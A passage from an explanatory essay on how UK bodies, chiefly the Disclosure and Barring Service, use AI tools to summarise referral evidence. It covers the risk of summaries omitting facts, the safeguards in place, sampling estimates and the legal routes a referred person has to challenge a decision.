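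English courts have dealt with a similar problem in civil servants' briefings to ministers. In a 2005 case about a ban on the herbal remedy kava-kava, the Court of Appeal held that a minister need not know everything relevant to a decision, but must know enough to consider everything the law requires him to consider. If the same principle applies to an AI summary, a person could challenge a decision because the official never learned an essential fact. The person would have to show that the official relied on the summary and that the fact was missing from it, which is difficult without a copy. They would not have to show why the model omitted the fact.

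In Britain, a Home Office tool writes summaries of asylum interviews for the officials who decide the claims. Illingworth (2026) reports in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* that claimants can correct the record of their interview but are not told about the summary and can't see it. Of the 203 summaries the Home Office checked, 45 (22%) failed. The department has not published the form its checkers used, so it is unclear how many failed because they left something out.

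### AI summaries of barring referrals

The Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS) keeps lists of people who may not work with children or vulnerable adults. According to DBS, the scheme covers England, Wales and Northern Ireland, while Scotland has an equivalent that recognises DBS decisions. Employers in certain kinds of work must refer a person to DBS if that person may have harmed someone in their care. It is a crime for a barred person to seek such work. A wrong decision can end the career of an innocent care worker or allow a dangerous one to keep working.

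In October 2026, DBS published a transparency record for its Barring Referral AI Summary Tool. *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children* (Illingworth, 2026) quotes the main parts of the record. The tool reads the evidence in each referral that arrives through the online portal and writes a summary that cites the original document for every point. The summary is attached to the case when a caseworker first opens it for triage, the initial look at whether the case should go further.

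One model finds relevant passages in the documents, a second writes captions for images, and a third, OpenAI's open-weight GPT OSS 120B, writes the text. A fact could disappear at any stage. The search might miss an important page, or a caption might describe a photograph of an injured arm without mentioning the injury.

The record lists omissions, inaccuracies and over-reliance by caseworkers among the risks. Software checks that each statement in a summary follows from the passages the search found. Illingworth points out that this doesn't test whether the search found the right passages, so a summary could pass even if it missed a whole page. The citations don't test this either.

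DBS relies on its caseworkers to catch what the software misses. According to the record, they "still review the evidence and make all decisions as before". The record also lists training, management oversight and sampling of the summaries. Illingworth objects that this amounts to telling people to rely on the tool less. That is a fair criticism of the training, but requiring caseworkers to read the source material is a real safeguard if they follow the rule.

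Judging by the workload, they could, at least for ordinary files. About 16 caseworkers handle roughly 1,200 cases a month, or 75 each. With about 150 working hours in a month, they have at most two hours per case, before subtracting meetings and leave. That is enough time to read 60 pages carefully, but not several hundred. It would be more useful to know how long caseworkers spend on the evidence now that they see a summary first.

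No accuracy figure has appeared either, by Illingworth's account. The record says that DBS tested the tool on invented data, then on 15 redacted training cases of up to 60 pages each, and then on about 140 real cases. Even a good result on 140 cases would leave room for serious omissions. Suppose the tool leaves out a decisive fact in 1% of cases. The chance that none of the 140 would contain such an omission is

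0.99¹⁴⁰ ≈ 24%

So DBS could have had about a one in four chance of seeing no serious omission, even if its testers would have recognised every one. At 1,200 cases a month, the same rate would produce about 12 summaries with a serious omission.

### What a referred person could learn and challenge

Suppose a school refers a teaching assistant for grabbing a child, and the file includes a colleague's statement that the child was about to run into the road. The summary reports the grab but omits the statement. The triage caseworker sends the case on.

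The teaching assistant could learn from the public record that DBS uses the tool to summarise every referral from the online portal, but not what the summary of her case contained. She could ask for a copy of her personal data, which should include what the summary records about her. DBS might withhold parts of it, for example to protect the child or the colleague.

If DBS is minded to bar her, it must send her the information it is relying on and give her eight weeks to respond. She can then point to the colleague's statement or obtain a new one. The reasons and evidence are probably enough in her case, because she was there and knows why she grabbed the child. Explaining why the model left out the statement would add little to her defence.

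If DBS bars her anyway, she can ask the Upper Tribunal for permission to appeal on the ground that DBS made a mistake of law or fact. The tribunal can hear her evidence and reach its own view of what happened, but it can't overturn a lawful decision merely because it would not have barred her. The appeal lets her supply the missing fact without proving anything about the tool.

The rules on automated decisions would probably not help her. Caseworkers make the decisions, so she would have to show that their involvement was not meaningful, and DBS could point to its requirement that they review the evidence. She would be better off arguing that DBS overlooked the statement.

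Her position would be stronger if the letter said that an AI tool had summarised the referral, enclosed the summary and listed the documents the tool had received. She is the person most likely to look for a missing statement, and she could see that it was missing by checking the list against the documents she knew existed. DBS would not have to explain how the model works.

None of these rights helps when an omission favours the person under review. Suppose a different care worker's file contains an earlier complaint about him, the summary leaves it out, and the caseworker closes the case at triage. The care worker has no reason to object. The people he might harm don't know that DBS has made a decision, so they can't ask for its reasons.

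Only DBS, or someone else with access to its files, could find such a mistake. DBS could take a random sample of cases closed at triage and have a caseworker read each file in full before seeing the summary. If 1% of the summaries lacked a decisive fact, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. At two hours per file, the reading would take 600 hours, or about a week's work for each of the 16 caseworkers.
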